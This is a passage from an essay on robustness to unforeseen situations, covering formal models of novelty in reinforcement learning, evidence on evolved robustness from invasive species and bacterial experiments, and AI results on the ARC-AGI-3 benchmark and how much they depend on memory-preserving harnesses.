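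The rule does not determine how much probability markets should get. Keeping the old proportions is not always sensible either, because traders bring lorries, so learning that the town has markets is a reason to expect more lorries. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø extended the model to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe, and who may look forward to this or fear it. The extended model again includes a probability for "something else", along with a value for it that people have to supply themselves.

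### Reinforcement learning with a growing list

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* describes an MDP that grows as the agent discovers new states. Each new state starts with the average value of the states the agent already knew, and experience then corrects that value. For example, if the known squares of a town are worth 12, 14, 16 and 18 points, a new square starts at 15.

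The paper proves that the agent's total regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for the best methods that know every state from the start. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per episode. But not knowing every state at the start adds a term to the upper bound on regret. In a task with 50 steps per episode, 200 states and 4 actions, that term is about 50 times as large as the usual main term, ignoring constants and logarithms.

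The proof assumes a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. This limits how good a surprise can be. Bad surprises matter less in this model than in life because every episode starts from the same place, so a robot that falls into the canal in one episode begins the next at the depot. The agent has the same few actions in every state, so it can never discover a new one, such as leaving a parcel with a neighbour. The full set of states is finite and fixed from the beginning, and, as in the economists' models, only the agent doesn't know it.

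### Learning without repetition

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) drop the list of states in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They want a theory for agents that never stop learning and live in a world much bigger than themselves. In their "history process", the environment can be any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation based on everything that has happened so far. Nothing has to repeat, and the agent can never return to an earlier situation because its history has grown. This resembles Legg and Hutter's set-up, but it doesn't require that a computer program be able to calculate the probabilities.

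Such a general world makes it hard to judge an agent. Suppose its first choice, made in complete ignorance, leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to choose the easy game will earn more than a far better learner that chose Go. Elelimy and colleagues therefore compare an agent only with altered versions of itself, in the situations it actually reached:

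deviation regret = (1/T) Σ (return from time t with the change − return from time t without it), summed over t = 1, …, T

An agent has adapted well to the world it found itself in, relative to a chosen set of changes to its behavior, if none of those changes would have brought it more reward on average. One such change might be to follow a single fixed policy throughout. The measure does not rank agents, since two agents usually end up in different situations.

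They tried it on a simulated swimming creature that PPO, a standard learning program, had to control without any restarts. In all ten runs, the program learned for a while and then failed within about the first 20 million of 50 million steps. Earlier snapshots of its network would almost always have earned more reward from that point on, so the program had learned better policies and then lost them. The experiment gives some support to the complaint that methods designed for episodes do badly without them, but it covers only one method and one task.

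The theory still fixes the possible actions and observations in advance, and the reward for each. The proof that an agent can estimate its deviation regret requires the agent to take every available action with at least some minimum probability at each step. If that minimum is one in a thousand and the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, it will steer towards the canal at least once every 100 seconds on average. The theory is meant for environments where some mistakes can't be undone, but the proof requires the agent to keep trying actions that may be such mistakes.

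### Goals that no reward expresses

Elelimy and colleagues still assume that a single numerical reward can represent the agent's goal. Abel and colleagues count this "reward hypothesis" among their three dogmas, though they criticize it less strongly than the other two. They cite a proof that it holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Someone who cannot rank justice against happiness, for example, has a goal that no single reward can represent.

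Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things routinely break these axioms, because many of their needs are limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal finds 10 units of food each day it goes out, with a 2 per cent chance of being eaten, and gains and risks nothing on days it stays in. Its goal is to gather as much food as possible while keeping the average daily risk at 1 per cent or less. The best policy is to go out on half the days, chosen at random. No reward added up over days makes that policy better than every other, because going out every day is best if a day out scores higher on average than a day in, and never going out is best if it scores lower.

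A limit on total risk can cover dangers that no one has listed, much as natural selection removes animals regardless of what kills them. This breadth is the appeal of a minimal criterion, the term in open-ended search for a test of whether something is viable at all. An animal fails the test by dying, but an engineer who wants to keep a robot within its risk limit before anything goes wrong has to estimate the risk of each action, and that estimate leaves out unlisted dangers.

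### Definitions of novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, try to define what makes a situation new, which Lehman and colleagues had listed as a task for theorists. They hold that no procedure for generating novelties can be complete, because the things it starts from and the ways it can transform them together form a closed world. POET, which could invent higher stumps but never a river, fits that description. Boult and colleagues instead propose a test that anyone can apply to a situation after it has appeared. A state of the world is new if

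D(past state, present state) > δ for every past state

where D measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest difference that does not matter.

Boult and colleagues apply the same test separately to what the agent can observe, and also ask whether the agent itself recognises the situation as new. The answers can differ. Clear ice on a path may be new to the world but look like wet stone to the robot's camera. A scratch on the lens makes every picture look new although the town has not changed. They then use regret to measure how much the novelty matters.

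Boult and colleagues built an agent that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, using the laws of motion to predict the effect of each push. They then changed the environment without telling the agent. It did just as well under moderately different gravity or with a pole of a different length, even though its predictions were now wrong. A steady sideways force on the cart made it fail much more often. How new a situation is therefore doesn't determine how much it matters, and they say that no one can know the risk of an unknown thing until it becomes known.

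Their definition requires no list of novelties, but people still have to choose D and δ before anything new turns up. If D for the delivery robot compares only the positions of obstacles, a market with a clear lane through the middle does not count as new, even if the lane is full of children. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a new situation may affect the task in unpredictable ways.

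### Knowing that one is ignorant

The useful question about formalising the unforeseen is whether an agent can act well when it models only the fact that there are things it has not foreseen. Specifying the next surprise in advance is impossible by definition, for evolution as well as for a formal model, because an event specified in advance would not be unforeseen.

The unforeseen can sometimes be given a formal model, because one response can protect against many dangers. A forager who assigns a 5 per cent probability to a strange mushroom being "poisonous in some way I don't know" has reason enough to leave it alone, without knowing which poison it contains. But a robot that hears an unfamiliar alarm on a railway crossing may need to stop or to hurry, and it can't work out which from the probability it assigns to "something else". In such cases an agent needs a model of the specific thing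 it doesn't know about, and a model of its own ignorance is not enough.

The history process shows that a formal problem statement does not have to list situations, though Lehman and colleagues are right that the ordinary MDP leaves no room for new ones. A black-and-white camera with 100 by 100 points can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, including pictures of street markets, trams, and machines that no one has invented. A designer can therefore list the signals a robot can receive without limiting the situations it can meet.

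The set of pictures does not determine which ones should make the robot stop. That has to come from a reward, a measure of difference or a range of probabilities, which people choose before anything unexpected happens. They can choose well without foreseeing any particular event, as whoever first insisted that airliners carry spare fuel did. Experiments will have to settle whether formal methods can help people choose better than evolution's trial and error, and so far they have covered only simple tasks involving two levers, a pole on a cart and a simulated swimmer.

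## How robust evolved organisms are, and what evolution's example proves

Evolution has worked by trial and error for nearly four billion years, far longer than any formal method has existed. But this record is easy to misread, because people usually notice the survivors. Zebra mussels became famous when they spread through the Great Lakes, but nobody paid attention to the animals that came out of the same ballast tanks and died.

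### Organisms, lineages and life as a whole

"Robust" can describe an organism, a lineage or life as a whole. An organism is robust if it copes with new conditions during its own life, for example a toad that avoids a predator no toad has met before. A lineage can survive even if most of its members cope badly, as long as a few leave descendants that do better. Life as a whole continues as long as any lineage survives.

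Life as a whole has survived so far, but nearly all the species that ever existed are now extinct. Most estimates put the share above 99 per cent, and the palaeontologist David Raup put it at about 99.9 per cent. Some of these species changed so much that palaeontologists gave their descendants another name, but many others left no descendants.

A group of species can be very hard to wipe out even if each species is fragile. Suppose a shock kills each species with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, which is near the upper end of estimates for sea life in the extinction 252 million years ago. A group of ten species then has about a 60 per cent chance of dying out, while a group of 100 has only about a 0.6 per cent chance. This robustness depends on having many different designs and tolerating the loss of most of them, so it is less useful to a company that needs its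 one model of delivery robot to keep working.

Lehman and colleagues also expect lineages to become more robust as extinction removes the fragile ones, but the fossil evidence is mixed. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that, among organisms of a given kind, a group's risk of extinction was about the same however long it had existed. He suggested that groups improve but their rivals do too, so none gets safer. Later studies found some groups whose risk rose with age and others whose risk fell. In 1982 Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported that, outside mass extinctions, the extinction rate of sea animal families had fallen since the Cambrian period, as one would expect if life were becoming more robust. Other palaeontologists replied that later families may contain more species, so more species have to die out before a family disappears.

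### Introduced species and the zebra mussel

Species that people carry to other continents provide a more direct test. In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", under which roughly one introduced species in ten establishes a lasting population and roughly one in ten of those becomes a pest. In a 2005 study of fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that about half had established themselves and about half of those had spread. At those rates, 250 of every 1,000 introduced species would succeed at both steps, compared with about 10 under the tens rule. A later review by Jeschke and Petr Pyšek suggested that about a quarter of plants and invertebrates succeed at each step.

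Even the higher rates do not show that a typical animal would do well in a typical new place. Jeschke and Strayer found that people had introduced only about 5 per cent of native vertebrates in either direction. People tend to choose hardy or useful species, often release them several times, and usually take them to places with a similar climate. Failed introductions may also leave no record, which would make the success rate look higher than it was.

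The zebra mussel had several of these advantages. It comes from a small region of southern Russia and Ukraine, according to *The genome of the zebra mussel, Dreissena polymorpha*, and it had spread through Europe's rivers, canals and docks long before it reached America. The Great Lakes had unfamiliar fish and ducks, but they resembled the European lakes it already lived in, with cool fresh water, plenty of plankton and hard surfaces to cling to. It did so well there that it clogged water pipes, which cost power companies around the lakes more than $3 billion between 1993 and 1999. The quagga mussel, a close relative, has since replaced it in much of the Great Lakes.

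The zebra mussel's native region may also have prepared it to invade. In 2008 Carol Lee and Gregory Gelembiuk argued that disturbed habitats produce an unusual number of invaders. The waters around the Black and Caspian Seas, where the mussel evolved, have repeatedly changed in level and saltiness. Such changes could favour individuals that tolerate a wide range of conditions, or lineages that evolve quickly. *Evolutionary mechanisms of habitat invasions*, a later review, cites studies in which a wide variety of species evolved rapidly during recent invasions, whereas biologists had often assumed that tolerance alone explained invaders' success.

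If Lee and Gelembiuk are right, moving to an American lake was only one more change for a lineage that had already survived many. This fits Lehman and colleagues' account of how lineages become robust, but it makes the mussel a weaker example of success in wholly new conditions. The pattern could also have a simpler cause. Busy canals and shipping routes connect the Black Sea region with the rest of Europe, so its animals may just have had more chances to travel.

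### Bacteria in changing conditions

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what conditions a population faces. Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013), in *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism and preadaptation to novel environments*, raised some populations of the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* at a constant 31 degrees and others at temperatures that varied daily between 24 and 38 degrees and averaged 31. The bacteria from the varying temperatures grew better over a range of temperatures and alongside viruses and predators that had played no part in their selection. Their advantage was less clear with harmful chemicals. The trade-off was that they had become less dangerous to the fruit flies they infect.

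A larger experiment suggests that such broad benefits are not general. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) kept 180 populations for 79 days, half at 30 degrees and half at temperatures that changed between 20, 30 and 40 degrees every two hours. (One of the nine "species" was a second strain of *Serratia marcescens*.) Overall, the bacteria kept at fluctuating temperatures grew more when the temperature fluctuated, although only two of the nine showed a clear gain in yield individually. They did no better than the others at a constant 20 or 40 degrees and grew more slowly at a constant 30, so they had adapted to fluctuation itself and showed no sign of a wider tolerance.

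Shraddha Karve and colleagues (2015) grew the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in broth whose acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide they changed at random every day. After about 170 generations, the bacteria were no fitter under any of these three conditions, but they had become fitter in four new environments with no known connection to them. They had become better at pumping unwanted substances out of the cell, which may explain why they also resisted antibiotics. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they had not become more prone to mutate.

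The bacteria benefited only under stresses they had not faced before, which makes this one of the better pieces of evidence for robustness to novelty. In a further test of the same populations, Karve, Tiwary and colleagues measured individual cells in *Environmental fluctuations do not select for increased variation or population-based resistance in Escherichia coli* (2016). Under four new stresses (cobalt, zinc and the antibiotics streptomycin and norfloxacin), the cells started growing sooner and produced more offspring overall, though the gain in offspring was clear for every stress except zinc. The populations were no more varied than the controls, so diversity does not explain their success.

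However, one defence could work against several of these substances. Sutirth Dey, who led the research, told The Hindu that resistance to multiple drugs "is only to be expected" once the pumps work better. The pumps were far older than the experiment. Bacteria have lived with toxic metals for billions of years, and soil bacteria make streptomycin themselves. Norfloxacin is stronger evidence of robustness to novelty, because chemists invented it in the 1970s and the bacteria's distant ancestors could not have met it. But a pump that removes many kinds of molecule can also remove a new one.

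Adapting to change can also make later adaptation harder. Ketola and Kronholm (2023), in *Experimental evolution of evolutionary potential in fluctuating environments*, repeatedly measured *Serratia* clones after about 140 generations in steady or fluctuating temperatures. Genetic differences were about the same in both groups. But non-genetic variation in yield was 1.9 to 2.2 times as large in the bacteria from fluctuating temperatures, so their yield reflected their genes less closely.

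For example, suppose half the variation in a trait is genetic and the parents selected are 10 units above average. Their offspring will be about 5 units above average. If the non-genetic variation doubles, only a third of the total is genetic, and the offspring will be only about 3.3 units above average. Ketola and Kronholm did not measure how quickly the bacteria evolved afterwards. The ancestor was at least as variable as its descendants, so fluctuation may have preserved variability that steady conditions removed.

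*Invasion triple trouble* describes an experiment closer to a real invasion, in which *Serratia* had to invade small communities of other bacteria at steady or fluctuating temperatures. Its success depended on the conditions during the invasion, its own history and the history of the community. A newcomer's robustness therefore depends partly on its opponents, and a species that seems able to handle anything may have succeeded because the residents coped badly.

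### Selection among lineages

Unlike these experiments, *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) selected directly for evolvability, and did so for three years. It used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of its broth, and another that makes no cellulose and lives in the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. Every lineage had to mutate from one form to the other and back, within a few days each time.

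The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. When a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages whose genome-wide mutation rate had risen about 300-fold took over.

The last group evolved a more precise mechanism, in which one spot in a gene mutates back and forth. The gene controls cellulose and contained the sequence GGTGCCC. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an accidental second copy of these seven letters shifts the reading of everything after it. The gene then stops working and the cell builds a mat. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. Repeated sequences also make copying errors more likely, and earlier mutations had made this gene more active, which raised the error rate further. Mutations at this spot eventually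 became about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. The share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent, which raises the chance of surviving ten switches in a row from about 5 to 35 per cent.

Each mutation had spread because it helped cells at the time. Selection among lineages then favoured those whose past mutations happened to make the next switch easier. Barnett and colleagues thus demonstrated the lineage filter that Lehman and colleagues rely on. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* reports a related result from a long-running *E. coli* experiment, in which the most successful strains had the greatest potential to adapt further.

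However, Barnett and colleagues designed their experiment so that the bacteria faced the same two demands repeatedly, up to 80 times. This is closer to practising a fixed set of tasks than to meeting unforeseen conditions. The switch also had an unplanned benefit. Of the lineages that used it to change form in the six-day phase, 21 per cent also picked up another mutation, compared with 6 per cent of those that changed form in other ways, and some of these extra mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a genome with many such switches could produce combinations that suit new conditions, but they did not test this.

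They also note that selection among lineages is seldom so strict in nature. All four groups would have died out early if dead lineages had not been replaced. Disease-causing bacteria are a likely exception, since they must repeatedly evade an immune system, and their genomes contain many similar switches.

An ability that depends on a recurring pattern can also disappear when the pattern does. In the mammalian gut, *E. coli* often encounters the sugar lactose before another sugar, maltose, and lactose partly switches on the bacterium's genes for digesting maltose. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution in a dynamic environment* reports that wild strains lose this response in laboratories, where maltose does not follow lactose.

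### How protection lets components decay

In *Robustness and complexity* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues that when a system gets better at correcting the failures of its parts, natural selection maintains those parts less strictly, and they decay. He calls this the paradox of robustness.

Cancer is his main biological example. Suppose an animal species evolves an extra safeguard that kills most precancerous cells. A mutation that damages an older safeguard, such as a brake on cell division, used to reduce the number of offspring by 1 per cent and now reduces it by only 0.1 per cent. In a population of 300 breeding animals, chance tends to outweigh selection when the effect is smaller than about 1/(2 × 300), or 0.17 per cent, so the damaged brake can now spread by chance. If it does, the species can no longer lose the new safeguard without having more cancer than it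 started with.

Frank admits that compelling cases in biology are hard to find, because no one can watch the steps happen, and says his best example is computer storage. Engineers used to buy expensive disks that rarely failed. Now they usually spread data over several cheap disks, so that if one breaks, its data can be recovered from the others. Suppose an expensive disk has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and two cheap disks that hold the same data each have a 5 per cent chance. If the cheap disks fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.25 per cent, a quarter of the expensive disk's.

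The 0.25 per cent figure assumes that the two disks fail independently. A fire would destroy both, and if the system that combines them fails, the owner is left with two poor disks. If Frank is right, an organism's success with familiar disturbances may hide weaknesses that only an unfamiliar one would reveal. Frank himself is more hopeful. He thinks repeated layers of protection have left cells with very densely connected controls, which might help lineages adapt quickly, just as densely connected neural networks learn well. He offers this as a possibility and has not tested it.

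### What the existence proof establishes

Lehman and colleagues infer from evolution that formalisms are not logically necessary for robustness to the unforeseen. The inference is valid, because one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. The reservations about mussels and bacteria limit the counterexample but do not remove it. *E. coli* evolved its pumps without a mathematical definition of its task, and the pumps help against a drug that did not exist when they first evolved.

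But something can be logically unnecessary and still be needed in practice. The Colorado River cut the Grand Canyon without a survey, so cutting through rock does not logically require one. But the river took millions of years, and a railway company that needs a route through a hill by next summer has good reason to hire surveyors.

Evolution's success also cannot show that a formal problem statement would have made the results worse, because evolution had no way to use one and so provides no comparison. Anyone arguing that machine learning should rely less on formal problem statements needs evidence about methods that people could use.

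Most of evolution's robustness came from replacing the dead with the descendants of survivors. A lineage can be very robust this way even if its members are not. A designer who wants a single system to cope with novelty can therefore learn more from toads and Karve's bacteria, because their defences work within one lifetime.

### The price of evolution's search

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used to produce human brains. She counted the activity of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, mostly with nervous systems like those of tiny worms, and that each performed about 10⁴ operations per second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds,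 that comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Training runs for the largest AI models in 2025 used on the order of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations. Evolution's estimated total is about 100 trillion times the higher figure.

The estimate could easily be far higher than what repeating the result would require. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and most of the worms counted in the estimate contributed nothing to the human brain. Researchers could select for intelligence and discard failures early.

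The figure could also be too low, because it includes nervous systems but not the environment they evolved in. A simulation would also have to supply the weather, food and chemistry. This omission especially matters for Lehman and colleagues' argument, because they think lineages become robust through surprises from surroundings full of other evolving organisms. The figure is also for intelligence, and no one has made a comparable estimate for robustness, which bacteria have without neurons.

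Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search, however, because they can start from what it produced. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. Cotra's total for evolution is about 10¹⁷ times larger, and the largest AI models have already used more than 10²⁴ operations in training. If engineers could copy whatever makes brains learn well, they could skip the computation it took to find it. They already borrow from brains when they train language models on text that people wrote.

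Karve's experiment shows how much time a good starting point can save. Her bacteria became more robust in 30 days because they inherited working pumps and only had to improve them. But a search that starts from a finished product may keep that product's limits as well as its abilities. Text, for example, records what people noticed and thought worth writing down, but much less of the trial and error that made them cautious.

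### What observers are bound to find

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave another reason not to infer from human intelligence that a blind search produces intelligence easily. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens.

Suppose there are a trillion suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten, it appears on 100 billion of them. If it evolves on one in a billion, it appears on only 1,000. In both cases, the people on these planets know that evolution produced intelligence there, so they cannot tell from that alone which case they are in. An engineer who copied evolution's method would have a fair chance of producing intelligence in the first case and almost none in the second.

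One reply is that a person should treat her own existence as evidence that the universe has many observers, because she was more likely to exist in such a universe. On that view, the first case gains 100 million times as much weight as the second. But the same reasoning would let her conclude, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is probably full of people, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the strength of the objection depends on which rule for reasoning from one's own existence is correct.

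They also looked for evidence less distorted by this selection effect. Octopuses and crows solve difficult problems, and their intelligence evolved separately from that of apes. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a simple wormlike animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. People could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence is evidence that evolution can produce such abilities more than once. It does not show how hard it was for evolution to produce that ancestor, or to get from an ape's abilities to a scientist's.

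The same selection effect weakens the best evidence of evolution's robustness, which is life's long survival on Earth. Every observer descends from an unbroken line of survivors. If nearly all planets with life lost it within a billion years, observers on the remaining few would still find that life on their own planet had always survived. The evidence from the mussels and the laboratory bacteria does not have this problem, because people would still have been there to record a failure.

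### A slow loop around faster learners

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives evolution a different role. It describes many systems as a slow outer loop around a fast inner one. The outer loop is wasteful, but it responds to what ultimately matters, such as death or bankruptcy. The inner loop learns from more convenient signals, which may be misleading. Evolution is an outer loop that produced brains able to learn within seconds, and it eliminates those whose learning goes badly wrong.

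Branwen explains the slowness with the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions, and a bankruptcy gives them one bit of information about all those decisions combined. They cannot tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or bad luck. With enough businesses, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, but this takes an enormous number of failures.

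Methods that trace results back to particular decisions need less experience than evolutionary methods. Branwen cites a 2017 comparison in which an evolutionary method for learning games needed 3 to 10 times as much play as methods that calculated how to adjust the network. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, a program that also built a model of the cart could succeed within about 10 attempts, while standard methods could struggle to do it in 10,000. But that program's calculations were too demanding for much harder problems.

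DeepMind combined both loops in 2018 to train agents for a team game of capture the flag. During each match, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. These points were frequent but could be misleading, because an agent could collect them while its team lost. After the matches, a second process compared a population of 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. The changes affected the rules for awarding points, so rules that led to bad habits eventually disappeared.

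On this view, evolution and formal methods can work together. A company may plan its deliveries with exact equations, but it will still do badly in the market if the equations leave out something important. Evolution's example then supports the lesson that something outside the formal objective should test the results, which is narrower than the lesson that we should use fewer formal problem statements. DeepMind's outer loop provided such a test only within the game, because people had also defined what counted as winning.

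The outer loop needs accurate copying as well as failure. Branwen argues that companies barely evolve, although they vary and the market eliminates many of them, because a successful company cannot copy itself accurately. Delivery robots would not have this difficulty, since their software can be copied perfectly.

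## How AI systems trained on fixed problems handle new situations

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues expected AI systems to remain fragile in situations with little precedent in their training, citing driving and abstract puzzles as examples. Later results on puzzles count against this prediction more clearly than those on driving.

### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues doubted that a self-driving car trained in America could cope in Britain. They also pointed out that self-driving cars falter in rare situations that people find trivial, such as following a trailer loaded with traffic lights or meeting a plastic bag blowing across the road.

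British roads would be out-of-distribution for a self-driving car trained in the United States, but they are hardly an unknown unknown. A company that plans to operate there can find out in advance that the British drive on the left, and prepare. Waymo started in Tokyo in 2025 by having people drive its cars manually to collect data. The same year, Elon Musk said Tesla had trained its system for China partly on internet videos of Chinese streets. Wayve, a British company, said about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, were enough to adapt its system to the United States.

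Someone who drives for an hour a day needs more than 16 months to drive 500 hours, while a tourist in a hire car has to cope immediately. But 500 hours is very little compared with the experience such systems start from, so much of what Wayve's system learned in Britain probably carried over.

These cases don't show whether the paper's example is right, because a company that collects local data first is following anticipate-and-train. A direct test would put a car trained without British data on British roads with a safety driver, and have an outside body count how often the driver had to take over. Even a perfect result would only show that the car could handle a difference its makers already knew about.

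### Games without instructions

Puzzles provide more direct evidence. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks from ARC Prize, which defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Lehman and colleagues noted that language models had until recently failed at ARC's puzzles, even though the puzzles look simple. They argued that a new kind of task with little support in the training data is in effect an unknown unknown for the model. Success on ARC should count against their argument if failure supported it.

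ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, model how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. For example, a game might show a blue square, some grey lines and a red bar that shrinks every turn. The player presses a key and the square moves right. Another key rotates a grey line, but only when the square is next to it. After more experiments, the player works out that the lines are gates and that the square has to reach a corner before the bar runs out.

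According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of these environments. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. The benchmark scores players on how few actions they need as well as on whether they finish, so trying every key everywhere earns a low score.

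When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, both newer models. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16 per cent in July and beat five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of test conditions and 99.9 per cent under another.

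### How much depended on memory

The two conditions differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a company designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

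| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and condensing old context instead of cutting it off. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

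The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the same Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

That is the right comparison for measuring progress between models, but the Provider Adapter result better shows whether Astra can cope with novelty. A person who forgot her reasoning after every key press would also play badly, and remembering it gives the model no advance knowledge of the game. When Astra could remember its earlier reasoning, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. Much of its difficulty on the Standard harness therefore came from losing track of its work rather than from an inability to learn unfamiliar rules. Memory does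 not explain the whole improvement, because Astra also scored eight times as much as Sol without it.

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of moves. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

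Other companies' models reached similar scores within weeks. In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It also listed Astra at 99.95 per cent, which matches Astra's score on the Provider Adapter harness. The newer scores may therefore also depend on companies' own memory features.

### What the games leave out

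ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format and deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals.

Learning is much easier in a deterministic game. If a key opens a gate once, it will open it again in the same situation, so one trial is enough. But if a delivery robot tries a new kind of ramp on which its wheels slip one time in ten, it has a 35 per cent chance of crossing ten times without slipping (0.9¹⁰), and might wrongly conclude that the ramp is safe. A player also knows that the game has a goal and that people can reach it, whereas nobody has checked that the robot can get through a street market.

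The games hardly test caution either. Lehman and colleagues define robustness to the unforeseen as the capacity to succeed "or at least fail gracefully". A forager who leaves a strange mushroom alone is robust in this sense, although she learns nothing about the mushroom. When a game rewards finishing in few actions and bad moves harm no one, the best policy is to experiment boldly. A system could get a perfect score without being able to tell when an experiment is too dangerous to try.

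Lehman and colleagues had also worried that small errors would build up over long tasks, but an agent can correct its errors. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a set of tools for a maze game with guards and moving patrols, including one that checked its predictions against what it observed. An agent that errs on one step in 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps without an error. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing the 200 steps with no uncorrected errors is about 82 per cent.

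This works well in a game, where the screen shows the result of each move immediately. But an agent that orders the wrong part for a machine may not find out for a week, and by then it has based other decisions on the mistake. Astra's success therefore weakens the argument that errors must accumulate, but mainly for tasks that give quick and reliable feedback.

### Games whose rules change

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, proposed a harder kind of game. They thought AI programs had mastered chess, Go and the Atari games without becoming generally intelligent because each game's rules stay fixed. Even in competitions for programs that play many games, a program can usually search ahead using a model of the game.

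A small experiment illustrates how learning programs can do poorly on cases missing from their training data. Two standard programs were trained on points that followed a regular pattern, with one stretch left out. Their average squared error was about 0.01 where they had data, but in the gap it was 0.42 for one and 0.29 for the other. A person would arguably have continued the pattern without difficulty.

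In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the effects of moves, the rewards, and the available actions and observations can change suddenly at any point. A chess player might find halfway through a game that rooks now move like bishops. More drastically, a player who has learned only backgammon might have to use the remaining pieces to play draughts. The agent doesn't know which game comes next, or even which games are possible.

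Samothrakis and colleagues suggested two levels of difficulty for a benchmark. A program trained on ordinary chess would first face variants with shuffled starting positions, boards of other sizes or new pieces, which they called "near" out-of-distribution. After training on the variants, it would play poker or backgammon, which they called "far". It would see perhaps five to ten demonstration games and have no model of the rules to search with. They proposed similar steps from poker to chess or Go, and from Super Mario to Pac-Man.

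This classification suits a program that has only played chess. A language model's training data includes text about poker, backgammon and Go, so a "far" game may be less novel to the model than an obscure chess variant. A game would be new to the model only if someone invented it after the model's training ended.

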